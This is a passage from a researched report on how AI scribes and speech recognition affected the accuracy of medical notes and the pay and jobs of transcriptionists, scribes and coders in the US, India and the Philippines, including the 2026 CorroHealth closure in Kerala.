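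For the third set of figures, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *One note in three* and note its ties to a supplier. The three sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because each is a share of something different.

| Evidence | Omissions | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
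| Ontario's tests | 30% of suppliers | 45% of suppliers |
| Sentence check cited by Fox and colleagues | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts | 1.47% of sentences in the notes |

Fox and colleagues ran their own audit in August 2026. They gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, none with real patients. They then used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes and to try to refute each error found. At least one error survived in 31.3 percent of the notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and the figure falls to 24.8 percent without the invented names and dates that a record would have prevented. Two clinicians separately reviewed samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

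The most useful result is that the error count depended heavily on the standard used. When Fox and colleagues changed only the AI reviewer's instructions, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the notes they sampled contained an error. A supplier's error rate therefore means little without the rules for counting errors, and the same was true of a transcription company's score of 99.

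Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study that found invented content in 31 percent of its AI notes and in 20 percent of notes that doctors wrote for the same visits. A test at the Veterans Health Administration showed a wider gap between AI and human notes. Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from recordings of the same five consultations, and 30 raters scored them without knowing which notes were written by AI. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*. The difference was largest for a patient with back pain, where people averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI scribes averaged 20.3. That recording had background noise, according to epocrates.

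The human writers in that test were doctors, pharmacists and nurses, according to UW Medicine, so the test does not show how AI compares with a transcriptionist. The rating scale's reliability is also questionable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency notes in which two raters' scores on it barely correlated. But inconsistent rating alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 23 points.

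Complaints from users are a poor substitute for such tests. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examines 50,123 visits in which doctors could send written feedback through the software. They did so for fewer than 1 percent of visits, and all the comments came from 55 of the 470 doctors. Medication errors made up 18.5 percent of the safety comments. The low rate of feedback may mean that serious errors are rare, or that most doctors fix drafts without reporting the errors.

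### How long the checking takes

Average time savings already include the minutes doctors spend correcting drafts, so checking does not usually cancel the modest benefit. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two ambient scribes or to neither. Over two months, Nabla reduced time spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Doctors used the software in only about a third of visits, which may have diluted its effect. They said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate fall in documentation workload, though the research was generally weak.

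The result also depends on who wrote the notes before. That trial compared AI with doctors' usual practice, while *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared an ambient scribe with human scribes. With the AI, doctors typed more of the note themselves and spent longer on it. The notes were about as good for adult patients but worse for children. AI can therefore save time for doctors who used to write notes alone but add work for those who had a human scribe.

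Omissions are especially tiring to check for. A doctor can see an invented diagnosis on the screen, but to find a missing one she has to remember the conversation and compare it with the draft. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that this brings back part of the work the software was supposed to remove.

Some doctors appear to check very little. In the pilot that Taylor and colleagues studied, doctors left 15 percent of 960 drafts unchanged. One doctor changed an average of 2 percent of the words, and another changed 69 percent. If doctors had left drafts unchanged regardless of quality, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have gone into the record unedited with a potentially serious error. The real number could be lower, because doctors probably left the better drafts alone, or higher, because a doctor can edit a note and still miss the worst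 mistake.

### Did checking save jobs?

Transcription executives argued that software would always need editors. Clay wrote in 2019 that speech recognition was too unreliable to replace skilled transcriptionists, and that doctors were starting to dictate more as they tired of doing their own documentation. The error study supports her first point, since transcriptionists did most of the correcting. Many typists did become editors, but American employment kept falling, possibly because hospitals were unwilling to pay for all the checking they needed.

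A hospital could stop paying transcriptionists because the doctor was already responsible for the signed note. This removed the more thorough check, and the doctor's extra time did not appear in the transcription budget. *Use of speech-to-text technology for documentation by healthcare providers* (Ajami, 2016) describes a Boston hospital that saved $530,000 over two years by using speech recognition in radiology. In another study the paper reviews, radiologists spent about 50 percent longer with speech recognition than with ordinary dictation. These results show why a budget alone can be misleading, though they come from different places and don't show that the Boston hospital saved money by giving its own doctors more work.

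Rules have done little to replace the lost check. Clay complained that hospitals had no comprehensive quality programme for speech recognition like the one for transcriptionists. AHDI now recommends auditing all patient documentation, however it was created, which would also give its members work. According to CP24 (2026), Ontario's auditor found that doctors did not have to confirm that they had read an AI note, and recommended making confirmation mandatory. The responsible minister replied that doctors still make the final decisions. Mandatory confirmation might help, but doctors signed 16 notes with the blanks still in them, which suggests that confirming a note would be weak evidence of having read it.

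Much of the checking passed to doctors, often without extra pay. The need for checking also kept some editors employed, mainly where a transcription company corrected the draft before the doctor saw it. That arrangement can also work with newer software. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system where AI drafts the note and a human "virtual scribe" reviews and finalises it. Someone abroad could in principle do this job if the hospital allowed patient data to leave the country.

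AI may also take over some of the checking. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 percent of the statements in hospital summaries. The test didn't measure whether the checker could find information missing from the summaries. For now, an editor who has listened to the consultation has an advantage in finding such omissions.

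## What happened to pay, and where workers went next

Transcriptionists who stayed on to correct software drafts usually earned less per line than they had for typing. Their employers expected them to make up the difference by finishing more lines, and most could not. American trade magazines recorded the results in some detail, but there is much less evidence from India and the Philippines. Nobody seems to have followed a group of transcriptionists in any of the three countries into their next jobs.

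### Why faster work could pay less

After a cut in the line rate, a worker keeps the same income only by producing more lines:

lines needed = old lines × old rate ÷ new rate

*Let's Do the Math* (Kivi, 2018) gives typical American rates of 8 cents for a typed line and 4 cents for an edited one, so workers had to edit twice as many lines to earn the same amount. It reports that almost every national transcription company expected full-time staff to type 1,200 lines in an eight-hour shift. At 150 lines an hour, a typist earned $12 an hour. The table shows what the same person would earn by editing.

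| Gain in output | Lines edited per hour | Hourly pay at 4 cents | Change from $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 188 | $7.50 | –38% |
| 40% | 210 | $8.40 | –30% |
| 50% | 225 | $9.00 | –25% |
| 100% | 300 | $12.00 | none |

Reported gains in output were well short of 100 percent. In *MTs Seek a Fair Shake* (Eramo, 2012), Anne Collins, who managed a large hospital transcription department in Orlando, says output rose by 25 percent after her hospital installed speech recognition. *Shifting Gears* (Chavis, 2007) quotes an early user who put the gain at 35 to 40 percent. A 50 percent gain is plausible for the better systems of the late 2000s, but an editor would still have earned a quarter less per hour.

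Kivi estimated that editors managed 200 to 240 lines an hour. He took a fifth off the 250 to 350 lines that companies' software recorded, because the software didn't count the time editors spent opening and closing files. A fifth off 350 is actually 280, not 240. At that speed, the fastest editors would have earned $11.20 an hour, still less than his typist.

Kathy Nicholls, a consultant, told Eramo that the promise of doubled output came from the companies selling the software. Collins called that promise "the big lie".

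The lower rate saved employers more than faster work alone would have. At that rate, the labour cost of 1,000 lines fell from $80 to $40. If output had risen by half and the company had kept paying $12 an hour, the cost would have fallen to about $53. A third of the company's saving came out of the editor's hourly pay. Carole Gilbert, who owned a small transcription business and edited part-time for a larger one, said in *Life on the Low End of the Pay Scale* (Schaeffer, 2015) that companies had paid for the software by cutting line rates by a third to a half. Hospitals probably received some of the saving as lower prices.

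Fast typists, who had spent years building their speed, lost the most. Someone who typed 100 lines an hour and edited 200 would have earned $8 an hour at either task. Someone who typed 250 lines an hour earned $20, and would have needed to edit 500 to earn the same. Kivi says that editors rarely averaged 300 and that nobody reached 400. At 300 lines, the fast typist's pay fell by 40 percent, to $12.

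The software did not make any of this inevitable. Collins earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for lines above a minimum, and her hospital paid the same bonus for edited lines as for typed ones.

### Rates that workers and managers reported

The next table lists American line rates from the trade press, which are individual reports and estimates, not survey results. The 2012 rates come from Eramo, the 2015 rates from Schaeffer, the 2018 rates from Kivi, and the last row from Chavis (2020), in *Documentation Integrity in the Age of Speech Recognition*.

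| Year | Whose rates | Typed line | Edited line | Extra lines needed to match typing pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A hospital transcriptionist in Oregon | 9 cents | 5 cents | 80% |
| 2012 | Independent contractors, according to the same person | 6–9 cents | 3–5 cents | 80–100% |
| 2015 | Usual rates, according to a Florida instructor | 8 cents | 4 cents | 100% |
| 2018 | Industry average | 8 cents | 4 cents | 100% |
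| 2018 | One large company after a pay cut | 7 cents | 3 cents | 133% |
| 2020 | An AHDI director's estimate | – | 50–60% of the typed rate | 67–100% |

Inflation had already cut the real pay for a typed line by about a third. Transcriptionists on piece rates earned 7 to 9 cents a line in 1999, and 8 cents was still normal in 2018, although US consumer prices had risen by about half. The 4 cents paid for an edited line in 2018 was worth less than 3 cents in 1999 money.

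Most workers did some transcription and some editing. The Oregon transcriptionist spent 90 percent of her time on editing. If her lines divided the same way, she averaged 5.4 cents a line and would have had to produce two-thirds more lines to earn what she had earned at 9 cents a line when she started in the early 1990s.

Employers said they paid less for editing because it took fewer keystrokes than typing. A transcriptionist who wrote to For The Record earned 10 cents a line for typing and 4 for editing, and her employer gave her this reason. She objected that computers can type, and that her value lay in noticing when the software had put down the wrong drug. The error study by Zhou and colleagues supports her, but employers paid editors by the line regardless of how many dangerous mistakes the editors caught.

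Some pay cuts did not show up in the per-line rate. Kivi says large companies kept manual typing for speakers the software could not understand. The remaining 8-cent lines were therefore slower to type. He also told Eramo that some software suppliers advised hospitals not to pay for names, birth dates and other details that a template filled in, even though transcriptionists still had to check them.

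Short reports also paid badly. Suppose an editor corrects five lines a minute and needs one minute (an invented figure) to open and close each file. A 50-line hospital report takes her 11 minutes, so at 4 cents a line she earns $10.91 an hour. A radiology report, which averages 10 lines according to Kivi, takes three minutes, so she earns $8.00 an hour if she edits only those.

### Unpaid time and the minimum wage

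Transcriptionists paid by the line lost income whenever the queue was empty, the computer crashed or the doctor mumbled, whereas hospital staff on hourly pay still earned money while they waited for work. Susan Whatley, who coordinated transcription and coding courses at a Florida college, told Schaeffer that a transcriptionist had to type 1,800 lines a day for 50 weeks to earn $36,000. Earning the same amount at the editing rate took 3,600 lines a day. Many of Whatley's former colleagues said they logged in and ran out of work.

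The switch from hourly pay to pay by the line could be abrupt. In 2013 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center outsourced its transcription to Nuance, which offered the hospital's staff jobs at 8 cents a line instead of $12 to $22 an hour. Schaeffer cites a newspaper report that Cindy Cromie's income for two weeks fell from $1,012 to $330. Nuance had to add $26.86 to bring her up to the minimum wage. Eighty hours at the federal minimum of $7.25 would have come to $580, so Nuance probably credited her with far fewer hours than that. One pay packet from a new employer may exaggerate the lasting loss.

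Several groups of transcriptionists sued over unpaid time. In 2012, thirteen of them alleged that Transcend paid only for "hands-on-keyboard time" and not for other necessary work, which brought their pay below the minimum wage. Two former employees made a similar claim against M\*Modal in 2017 (Shaak, 2018, *Medical Transcriptionists Seek Unpaid Wages in Suit Against MModal*). MedQuist had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle claims that it had shortchanged about 28,000 current and former workers (Howard, 2009, *$1.5M Settles MedQuist Worker Class Action*). That is about $54 each, before any lawyers' fees.

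These laws protect employees, but many editors are independent contractors. An AHDI director told Chavis that she thought the industry standard for editing was 150 to 200 lines an hour. At 4 cents a line, an editor who completes 150 lines an hour earns $6.00. An employer would have to add $1.25 an hour to reach the federal minimum wage. Contractors don't get this supplement, and they also pay the employer's half of payroll taxes and buy their own equipment and health insurance. The Oregon transcriptionist had tried contracting and said nothing was left after these costs.

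Benefits improved for some transcriptionists and worsened for others. Lee Tkachuk, who ran a transcription company, told Schaeffer that benefits had improved because ten years earlier many transcriptionists had been contractors with none. Whatley saw the opposite when three hospitals near her outsourced their transcription within 18 months. Almost all the transcriptionists lost their hospital jobs, pensions and health insurance. Both accounts can be right, since a contractor who joins a company's staff gains benefits, while a hospital employee who moves to the same company may lose some.

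Kivi reports that several large companies also cut the pay of transcriptionists who sent doubtful reports to quality reviewers. This gave transcriptionists a reason to guess at an unclear word instead of flagging it. Every company he knew of that did this had a large offshore workforce, and he concluded that these companies wanted American staff to quit so that they could avoid severance pay. He worked for a competitor with an all-American staff, and his evidence for the motive is thin.

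Teresa Gravlin, a transcriptionist in Michigan, went through almost every stage of the decline. In *An MT's Farewell Letter to the Industry* (Gravlin, 2016), she says she grossed $80,000 a year when she started in the 1990s. One employer sent its work to the Philippines without telling her, and she left when it asked her to take a pay cut. Speech recognition then halved her pay per line. Her output later fell from more than 2,500 lines a day to fewer than 400, and in 2016 she learned by email that the hospital's doctors would use front-end speech recognition and correct their own text. She lost her job at 50, after 21 years.

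Her figures are believable for a very fast worker. Someone who transcribes 2,500 lines a day for 250 days at 4 cents a line earns $25,000, and she reports making less than $30,000 in her last full year. But her starting income was far from typical, and as a contractor she may have had to pay expenses out of it.

### American pay after inflation

The official figures show a smaller fall in pay than these accounts suggest. US consumer prices rose by about 93 percent between 1999 and May 2025. The table raises the 1999 wages in Shniper by that amount and compares them with the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025. The Bureau gives the highest and lowest pay for 2025 as annual figures, so the table converts them to hourly pay by assuming 2,080 hours of work a year.

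| Hourly pay of American employees | 1999 | 1999 in 2025 prices | 2025 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth earned less than | $8.38 | $16.20 | $13.58 | –16% |
| Median | $11.67 | $22.50 | $19.43 | –14% |
| Highest-paid tenth earned more than | $16.17 | $31.20 | $26.90 | –14% |

Median pay for a full-time year in 1999 would be worth about $46,800 today. The median in 2025 was $40,410, about $6,400 less. Pay fell by a similar proportion at the top, middle and bottom, though different people were at each point in the two years.

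Pay depended heavily on the employer. In 2025 the median hospital transcriptionist earned $46,750, almost exactly the inflation-adjusted 1999 median for the whole occupation. The median in administrative and support services, which includes transcription companies, was $33,280, or 29 percent less. Hospitals cut most of their transcription jobs after 2010, so the overall median probably fell partly because the better-paid jobs disappeared.

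People in the trade gave far gloomier estimates. Tkachuk said that average pay had dropped from $55,000 to about $35,000 in ten years. Her starting figure is hard to believe, because nine out of ten American transcription employees earned less than about $33,700 in 1999. Kivi estimated that editors earned $8 to $10 an hour in 2018, or about $10 to $13 in 2025 prices. That is less than the $16 an hour equivalent to $33,280 a year. His estimate may still be accurate for editors paid by the line, since the official category also includes hourly workers and temporary staffing firms.

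The official survey has a large gap too, because it leaves out the self-employed. In this trade, they include the people with no minimum wage or benefits, as well as any contractors who still earned well. The survey also doesn't follow individuals, so a transcriptionist who went from $16 an hour to nothing drops out of the figures. If the worst-paid workers left first, the median would have risen even if nobody got a raise.

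### Fewer courses for beginners

Many schools dropped their transcription courses as employers stopped hiring graduates. One Florida college did so after its placement rate fell to 50 percent. By 2018, according to Kivi, essentially all the dedicated transcription schools had closed. Some universities still offered a course or two, mostly on managing transcription.

He overstated it a little. Whatley was still coordinating a transcription programme in 2015, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes a certificate from a vocational school or community college as the usual way to enter the occupation. It expects about 6,200 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. But beginners have to compete with experienced workers for these jobs. Kivi said that a single advertisement drew hundreds of highly qualified applicants within a day.

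The closures did limited harm to young Americans, who could train for something else before spending money on a certificate. People already in the trade had a harder time. Kivi described long-serving transcriptionists without other options, and so many of them were looking for work that employers had little reason to raise pay. Jay Vance, a transcription manager, told Schaeffer that workers should refuse substandard pay, advice that works best for someone with another offer.

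### Pay in India and the Philippines

All the accounts so far come from Americans. Most appeared in For The Record, an American trade magazine, in articles that discuss offshore transcriptionists without interviewing any. They cannot show whether Indian companies also halved their line rates when they introduced speech recognition. An Indian typist on a monthly salary might have kept her pay but faced a higher daily target.

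Kivi wrote that offshore workers earned an average of $2 a day, but gave no source. This is the only offshore pay figure in these articles, and it is almost certainly wrong, because Kshetri and Dholakia report pay of $2,000 to $3,000 a year in India, or $8 to $12 a day over 250 working days.

The best pay data over time come from the Philippine central bank. Average pay in transcription and related work more than doubled in dollars between 2004 and 2010, when many American transcriptionists were moving to lower rates for editing. The bank's category was broader than medical transcription, and part of the increase came from a stronger peso, so the figures don't establish that medical transcriptionists got a raise. They are still some evidence against the assumption that American pay cuts spread to the Philippines.

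Offshore workers may even have gained work from editing. Collins told Eramo that companies often had Americans correct the drafts until the software had learned a doctor's voice, then sent the editing abroad. She didn't say how many companies did this. Where it happened, Americans first had their rate halved and then lost the job to someone in India.

### Remote scribes

After 2009, doctors increasingly used medical scribes, who follow the consultation and write the note as it happens. Remote scribes do this over an audio or video link. The HITECH payments that encouraged doctors to stop dictating also helped create this work, because many doctors hated typing into electronic records. The number of American scribes rose from 15,000 in 2015 to an estimated 100,000 in 2020, according to a 2020 article by Sarah Kwon of Kaiser Health News, republished by Fortune. Most worked in the examination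 room until the pandemic pushed more of the work online.

Kwon describes a podiatrist near Seattle who wore a camera on his glasses while his scribe, Jacqueline, watched from Mysore in southern India and entered the details into the patient's record. It was morning in Seattle and already dark in Mysore. The time difference had suited Indian typists, but a live scribe has to work the doctor's hours. She also can't replay a difficult sentence during the visit, though some remote scribes write their notes afterward.

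Indian scribes earned much less than American ones, but the gap was narrower than in transcription:

| Scribes in 2020 | Monthly pay |
|---|---|
| India, average on the job site Indeed | $500 |
| India, starting pay at Physicians Angels | $500–600 |
| India, senior staff at Physicians Angels | $1,000–1,500 |
| United States | about $2,500 |

The American figure is about five times the Indian average, compared with roughly ten times for transcriptionists in the early 2000s. The narrower gap doesn't show that scribing was the better job, because Indian wages in general had risen in between. The Physicians Angels figures come from the company's president, who said they excluded health and retirement benefits. One Dallas doctor paid the company $14 an hour for a scribe, or $2,240 for a 160-hour month. A new scribe received about a quarter of that, and a senior one roughly half or more.

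### Whether people moved or only companies

Former transcriptionists had many of the skills scribing requires, including understanding different accents and knowing medical terms. But the companies in Kwon's article recruited other people. Augmedix, which employed Jacqueline, looked for graduates with good English and trained them for about three months. An Augmedix subcontractor hired Chanchal Toor in 2015, after she had finished dental school and found few openings in India. Some of her colleagues had also trained as dentists or hoped to work in healthcare. IKS Health, an Indian company with 4,000 employees in 2020, used Indian doctors as scribes for American ones. In the United States, the typical scribe was a young person hoping for a medical career, whereas Gravlin was 50 and had worked from home for most of two decades.

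Kwon mentions no former transcriptionists among the scribes. Her article was about doctors and their scribes, so this omission is weak evidence that no transcriptionists became scribes. Still, laid-off transcriptionists would have had to compete with dental graduates for the same jobs, and the companies seem to have had plenty of graduates to choose from.

The companies themselves are easier to trace. M\*Modal grew out of MedQuist and CBay, the business that Raman Kumar launched in 1998. In 2019 the American manufacturer 3M bought M\*Modal's software, and the transcription and coding services arm became a separate company, AQuity Solutions. IKS Health, a company known for scribing, bought AQuity in 2023 for about $200 million.

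When AQuity was sold, its contracts and managers went with it, and so did its employees, at least on the day of the sale. The change of owner did not in itself change anyone's job. Someone would have to compare staff lists from before and after the sale to learn whether typists became scribes or coders. The purchase does show that a transcription business with thousands of staff was still worth buying long after the boom.

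In the United States, a little more is known about what transcriptionists planned to do next than about what they did. Whatley said that several whose hourly pay was about to end were considering moving to coding or other healthcare jobs, or leaving the industry. In 2016 Brandy Ziesemer told Chapman that emergency departments and many doctors were hiring scribes, and that hospitals were hiring people with transcription skills to clean up records that doctors had made by ticking boxes. Neither woman said how many transcriptionists moved into these jobs.

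### What ambient scribes mean for remote scribes

Kwon predicted in the article that software might replace human scribes, and ambient scribe software now does much of the work Jacqueline did. Its effect on remote scribes' jobs is hard to establish because nobody licenses scribes and the estimate of 100,000 in the United States was rough. Thousands of jobs in Mysore or Dallas could be lost without showing up in any official count.

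A doctor would do better to keep a human scribe if the time she saves, compared with an ambient scribe, is worth more than her fee. The scribe who costs $2,240 a month would have to save a doctor whose time is worth $150 an hour about 15 hours a month, or 43 minutes in each of 21 working days. The Dallas doctor used to have 20 charts to finish at the end of every day, and at that volume the scribe would have to save slightly more than two minutes per patient. That assumes the software is free, and any charge for it lowers the threshold.

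Two minutes is a plausible difference in some settings. In the emergency department study described earlier, doctors spent longer on their notes with an ambient scribe than with a human one. A doctor with simple, quiet consultations might lose almost nothing by switching. But hospitals see the scribe's invoice and usually don't see the extra time doctors spend on notes in the evening. They gave up transcriptionists for the same reason. Remote scribes may therefore lose work even where they save more than they cost.

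Some scribes could keep a narrower job. At the Massachusetts health system where a person finalises the AI's draft, scribing has become editing, as typing did with back-end speech recognition. A scribe paid by the hour keeps her rate when the software speeds her up, but a company that pays her by the note has the same reason to cut her rate as transcription companies did.

### From typing to coding

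Transcription companies most often recommended that transcriptionists move into medical coding, which uses the same vocabulary and pays better in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay for medical records specialists, a category that includes coders, at $51,140, 27 percent more than for transcriptionists.

Coding and billing also looked safer. Janis Smith, who led the Florida branch of AHDI, told Schaeffer that hospital managers saw transcription as a cost to eliminate, while coders and billers brought in revenue. Hospitals don't get paid if they stop coding their records, whereas they may not notice the damage from spending less on notes for years. The same reasoning applied abroad and helps explain why many Philippine transcription companies added coding.

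Individual coders can still lose their jobs even though records need to be coded. In 2026, a company quickly closed a coding operation in the southern Indian state of Kerala.

### CorroHealth closes in Kerala

On 3 July 2026 the American company CorroHealth dismissed its staff in Kochi and Kozhikode, most of them medical coders. They learned of it after reporting for work. Manorama News (2026) quoted one employee who had started at 7:45 and lost the job with half the day's work done. Workers cited in South First's *First round of talks fails to break deadlock over CorroHealth mass layoffs* (2026) said that even local managers seemed not to know in advance.

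Counts of the dismissed staff vary. An early Manorama News report put the number at nearly 700, and a news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, *Kerala Govt Intervenes After Mass Layoffs at Kochi Healthcare Firm* (2026), put it at around 900. The most reliable figure is probably "nearly 800", which both the company and the state government gave to the High Court of Kerala (2026). The state's lawyer said most of the dismissed staff were women.

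In its separation letters, CorroHealth blamed a prolonged decline in its hierarchical condition category (HCC) coding business. Medicare uses these categories to pay private insurance plans more for sicker members, so demand for the coding depends on federal payment rules as well as on software. The company's other explanations were vaguer. Kerala Kaumudi's *CorroHealth layoff* (2026) reports that it cited financial constraints, and in court it pleaded reasons beyond its control. When the state later asked it to reopen, its India head refused for "technical reasons", according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Five months' salary to soon reach account* (2026).

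Employees did not believe work had dried up. They pointed out that CorroHealth was still recruiting elsewhere in India and had kept its centres in Noida, Hyderabad and Coimbatore open. Hibi Eden, a member of parliament, said the company had praised its Kerala staff and sent many of them to train colleagues at other centres. Employee representatives alleged that the company wanted to escape Kerala's stronger labour protections and organised workforce. The state's labour minister, Bindu Krishna, said public information showed that the company was profitable. That doesn't disprove the stated reason, since a profitable company can still have a shrinking division, but it remains unclear why only the Kerala centres had to close.

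CorroHealth did not give AI as a reason for the dismissals. The claim that AI was responsible comes mainly from Vishnu TP, a former operations manager there, who told Onmanorama (2026) that a process which once needed about 100 coders now needed about 20 people to validate the software's output. He also said the company was moving from conventional coding to other records work in Noida. He knew the business first-hand, but he belonged to a group campaigning for the dismissed workers, and no published data support his figures. Susanth Kurunthil, who runs Kerala's Infopark technology parks, said that no job losses there could be conclusively attributed to AI, though hiring had slowed in 2026.

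Even if Vishnu's ratio is right, it explains only part of the closure. Applied to 800 coders, it would have left 160 people checking codes in Kerala, but CorroHealth kept none. The closure makes more sense if the company was also moving work between cities or leaving a line of business. AI may have made that decision easier by reducing how many coders the company needed overall.

The state intervened on the first day and asked the company to hold off. On 6 July a labour officer directed it in writing to maintain the status quo. CorroHealth challenged this in the High Court, which ruled two days later that the letter was only part of the conciliation process and not binding. The judge added that the state had a social obligation to attempt a settlement. Meanwhile the company kept its offices shut. Each morning labour officials recorded the attendance of employees who turned up, then sent them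 home.

Krishna first refused to discuss severance because she wanted the jobs back. At the talks on 10 July, the state's labour commissioner asked whether CorroHealth could move staff to its other cities, or at least keep the most experienced. The company would not reverse its decision. Employees had demanded ten months' pay and the company had offered two. Government pressure raised the settlement to seven but saved no jobs. Kerala Kaumudi's *Salary dispute resolved* (2026) reports that CorroHealth paid the remaining five months' salary and permanently closed its Kerala operations.

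The dismissed employees were given a chance to apply for new jobs, although Kerala Kaumudi's *CorroHealth crisis* (2026) announced that 600 of them would soon have jobs at other technology companies. Another minister, P.K. Kunhalikutty, had reached an agreement with G-Tech, an association of such companies. G-Tech would open a website where the coders could upload their profiles, its members would hire on merit, and people who lacked the right skills would get training. Nobody had yet reported how many had found jobs. When the company made its final payment, the state was still saying it would explore ways to help.

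## What outsourcing jobs in India and the Philippines show so far

The CorroHealth closure cut nearly 800 jobs from an Indian technology industry that employs almost 6 million people, according to the industry's association. That loss is too small to show in the national totals, which are still rising in both India and the Philippines. But hiring has slowed in both countries, and by 2024 Philippine employers were advertising fewer than half as many call-centre jobs as in late 2022.

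### India's headcounts

Almost all the current Indian figures come from the industry itself. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates that the technology industry earned $315 billion in the year to March 2026, up 6.1 percent, while its workforce grew by 2.3 percent. The total includes software, outsourcing, engineering and hardware. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* gives the increase as 135,000 jobs, for a total of 5.95 million. The industry had added 133,000 the year before, according to Business Standard. On these figures,

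growth in revenue per worker = 1.061 ÷ 1.023 − 1 ≈ 3.7%

That is less than the 5 to 8 percent a year that NITI Aayog assumed for the price clients pay per worker in IT services, and some of it is inflation. Revenue has grown only slightly faster than employment. The estimates are also rough. Nasscom raised its figure for the previous year from $283 billion to $297 billion, a correction almost as large as a year's growth.

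Outsourced office work, which Nasscom calls business process management, brought in $59 billion, less than a fifth of the total. Employment there looks weaker. Trade figures reported by Reuters put India's BPO workforce at 1.65 million and show yearly job growth falling from 177,000 to about 17,000. The workforce is still growing, but only by about 1 percent a year.

The large technology companies publish headcounts every quarter. The table combines figures from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026).

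| Company | Quarter | Employees at the end | Change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | July–September 2026 | 598,056 | +4,258 |
| Infosys | July–September 2026 | 332,542 | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | April–June 2026 | 223,889 | –3,292 |

TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025 and has since added staff for three quarters in a row. At its latest pace, replacing that many would take almost five quarters. HCLTech also began hiring again after its spring decline. Together with Wipro and Tech Mahindra, these companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Much of the increase is due to TCS's job cuts, which lowered the 2025 figure. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, expects the five companies to add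 fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year, which he calls the lowest in the past decade.

By contrast, the staffing company Xpheno found that headcount at major Indian technology companies fell by 3 percent in 2026, the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in October. Xpheno counted IT and engineering staff, so both counts could be right if the companies lost engineers while adding other employees. The two counts may also cover different months.

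Infosys had only 551 more employees in September 2026 than a year earlier. In its IT services business, 12.7 percent of staff left voluntarily over those 12 months. If the same rate applied to the whole company, about 42,000 people left and Infosys replaced them all. A company with that turnover could shrink by about an eighth in a year just by not replacing people who leave, so counting layoffs would miss most of the change.

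### Who is losing out

Most warnings concern beginners, and Nasscom's president agreed in February that companies were recruiting less on university campuses. Wipro had hired only 1,000 new graduates by October, though it planned to match last year's total of 7,500 by March. Infosys, however, hired 8,000 graduates in six months while its workforce grew by only about 4,500, so the number of other employees must have fallen by around 3,500.

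Neeti Sharma of TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that layoffs were outpacing replacement hiring, particularly among people with five to 12 years' experience. She said the layoffs were mainly in software maintenance, manual testing and the simpler levels of technical support. Hiring in fields such as AI and cybersecurity was growing by about 16 percent a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3 percent. She doubted that the people losing jobs had the skills for the new ones.

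If Sharma is right, the industry is adapting without many of its experienced workers. A tester who has checked software by hand for ten years has much the same problem as the fast typists did when editing replaced typing. She costs more than a graduate, and software does more of the work she is good at.

### Philippine figures

The World Bank's most detailed work on AI and Philippine outsourcing is a case study by Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) in *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*. Using figures from the trade association IBPAP, they report that the industry had 1.82 million jobs in October 2024, or 3.7 percent of all Philippine jobs. Their breakdown adds up to 2.22 million, with 1.6 million people in contact centres, 250,000 in back-office work, 190,000 in healthcare services and 180,000 in IT. Some workers probably appear in more than one category, such as an agent who answers calls for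 a health insurer.

Contact centres had 1.68 million workers in June 2026, according to their trade association. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports growth of about 4 percent, which would be some 65,000 extra jobs. For the whole industry, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that IBPAP's roadmap had a target of 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in export revenue for 2026. IBPAP was still revising that target in June, and it is not a count of actual jobs.

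Official figures can't confirm this growth. The Philippine Statistics Authority counted 2,454 information and communication establishments in 2024, up from 2,256 in 2022 (Lopez, 2026, *Computer programming firms drive growth in PH information, communication sector*). An establishment may employ 20 people or 5,000, so we can infer little about jobs from this 8.8 percent rise. The official survey for 2021 found 849,058 outsourcing workers, less than half the trade's total for 2024. Three years of growth can't plausibly explain the whole gap, and differences in coverage probably explain much of the rest.

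Forecasts suggest that revenue will grow faster than employment. The headline of 菲律宾商报's *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026) predicts that the Philippine IT-BPM industry's revenue will reach $45 billion in 2027, with AI raising output without additional staff. Revenue was $40 billion in 2025, so it would grow by about 6 percent a year, all from higher revenue per worker. Even the revenue forecast is uncertain, because the low end of IBPAP's range for 2028 is only $43.3 billion.

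### Fewer adverts, more workers

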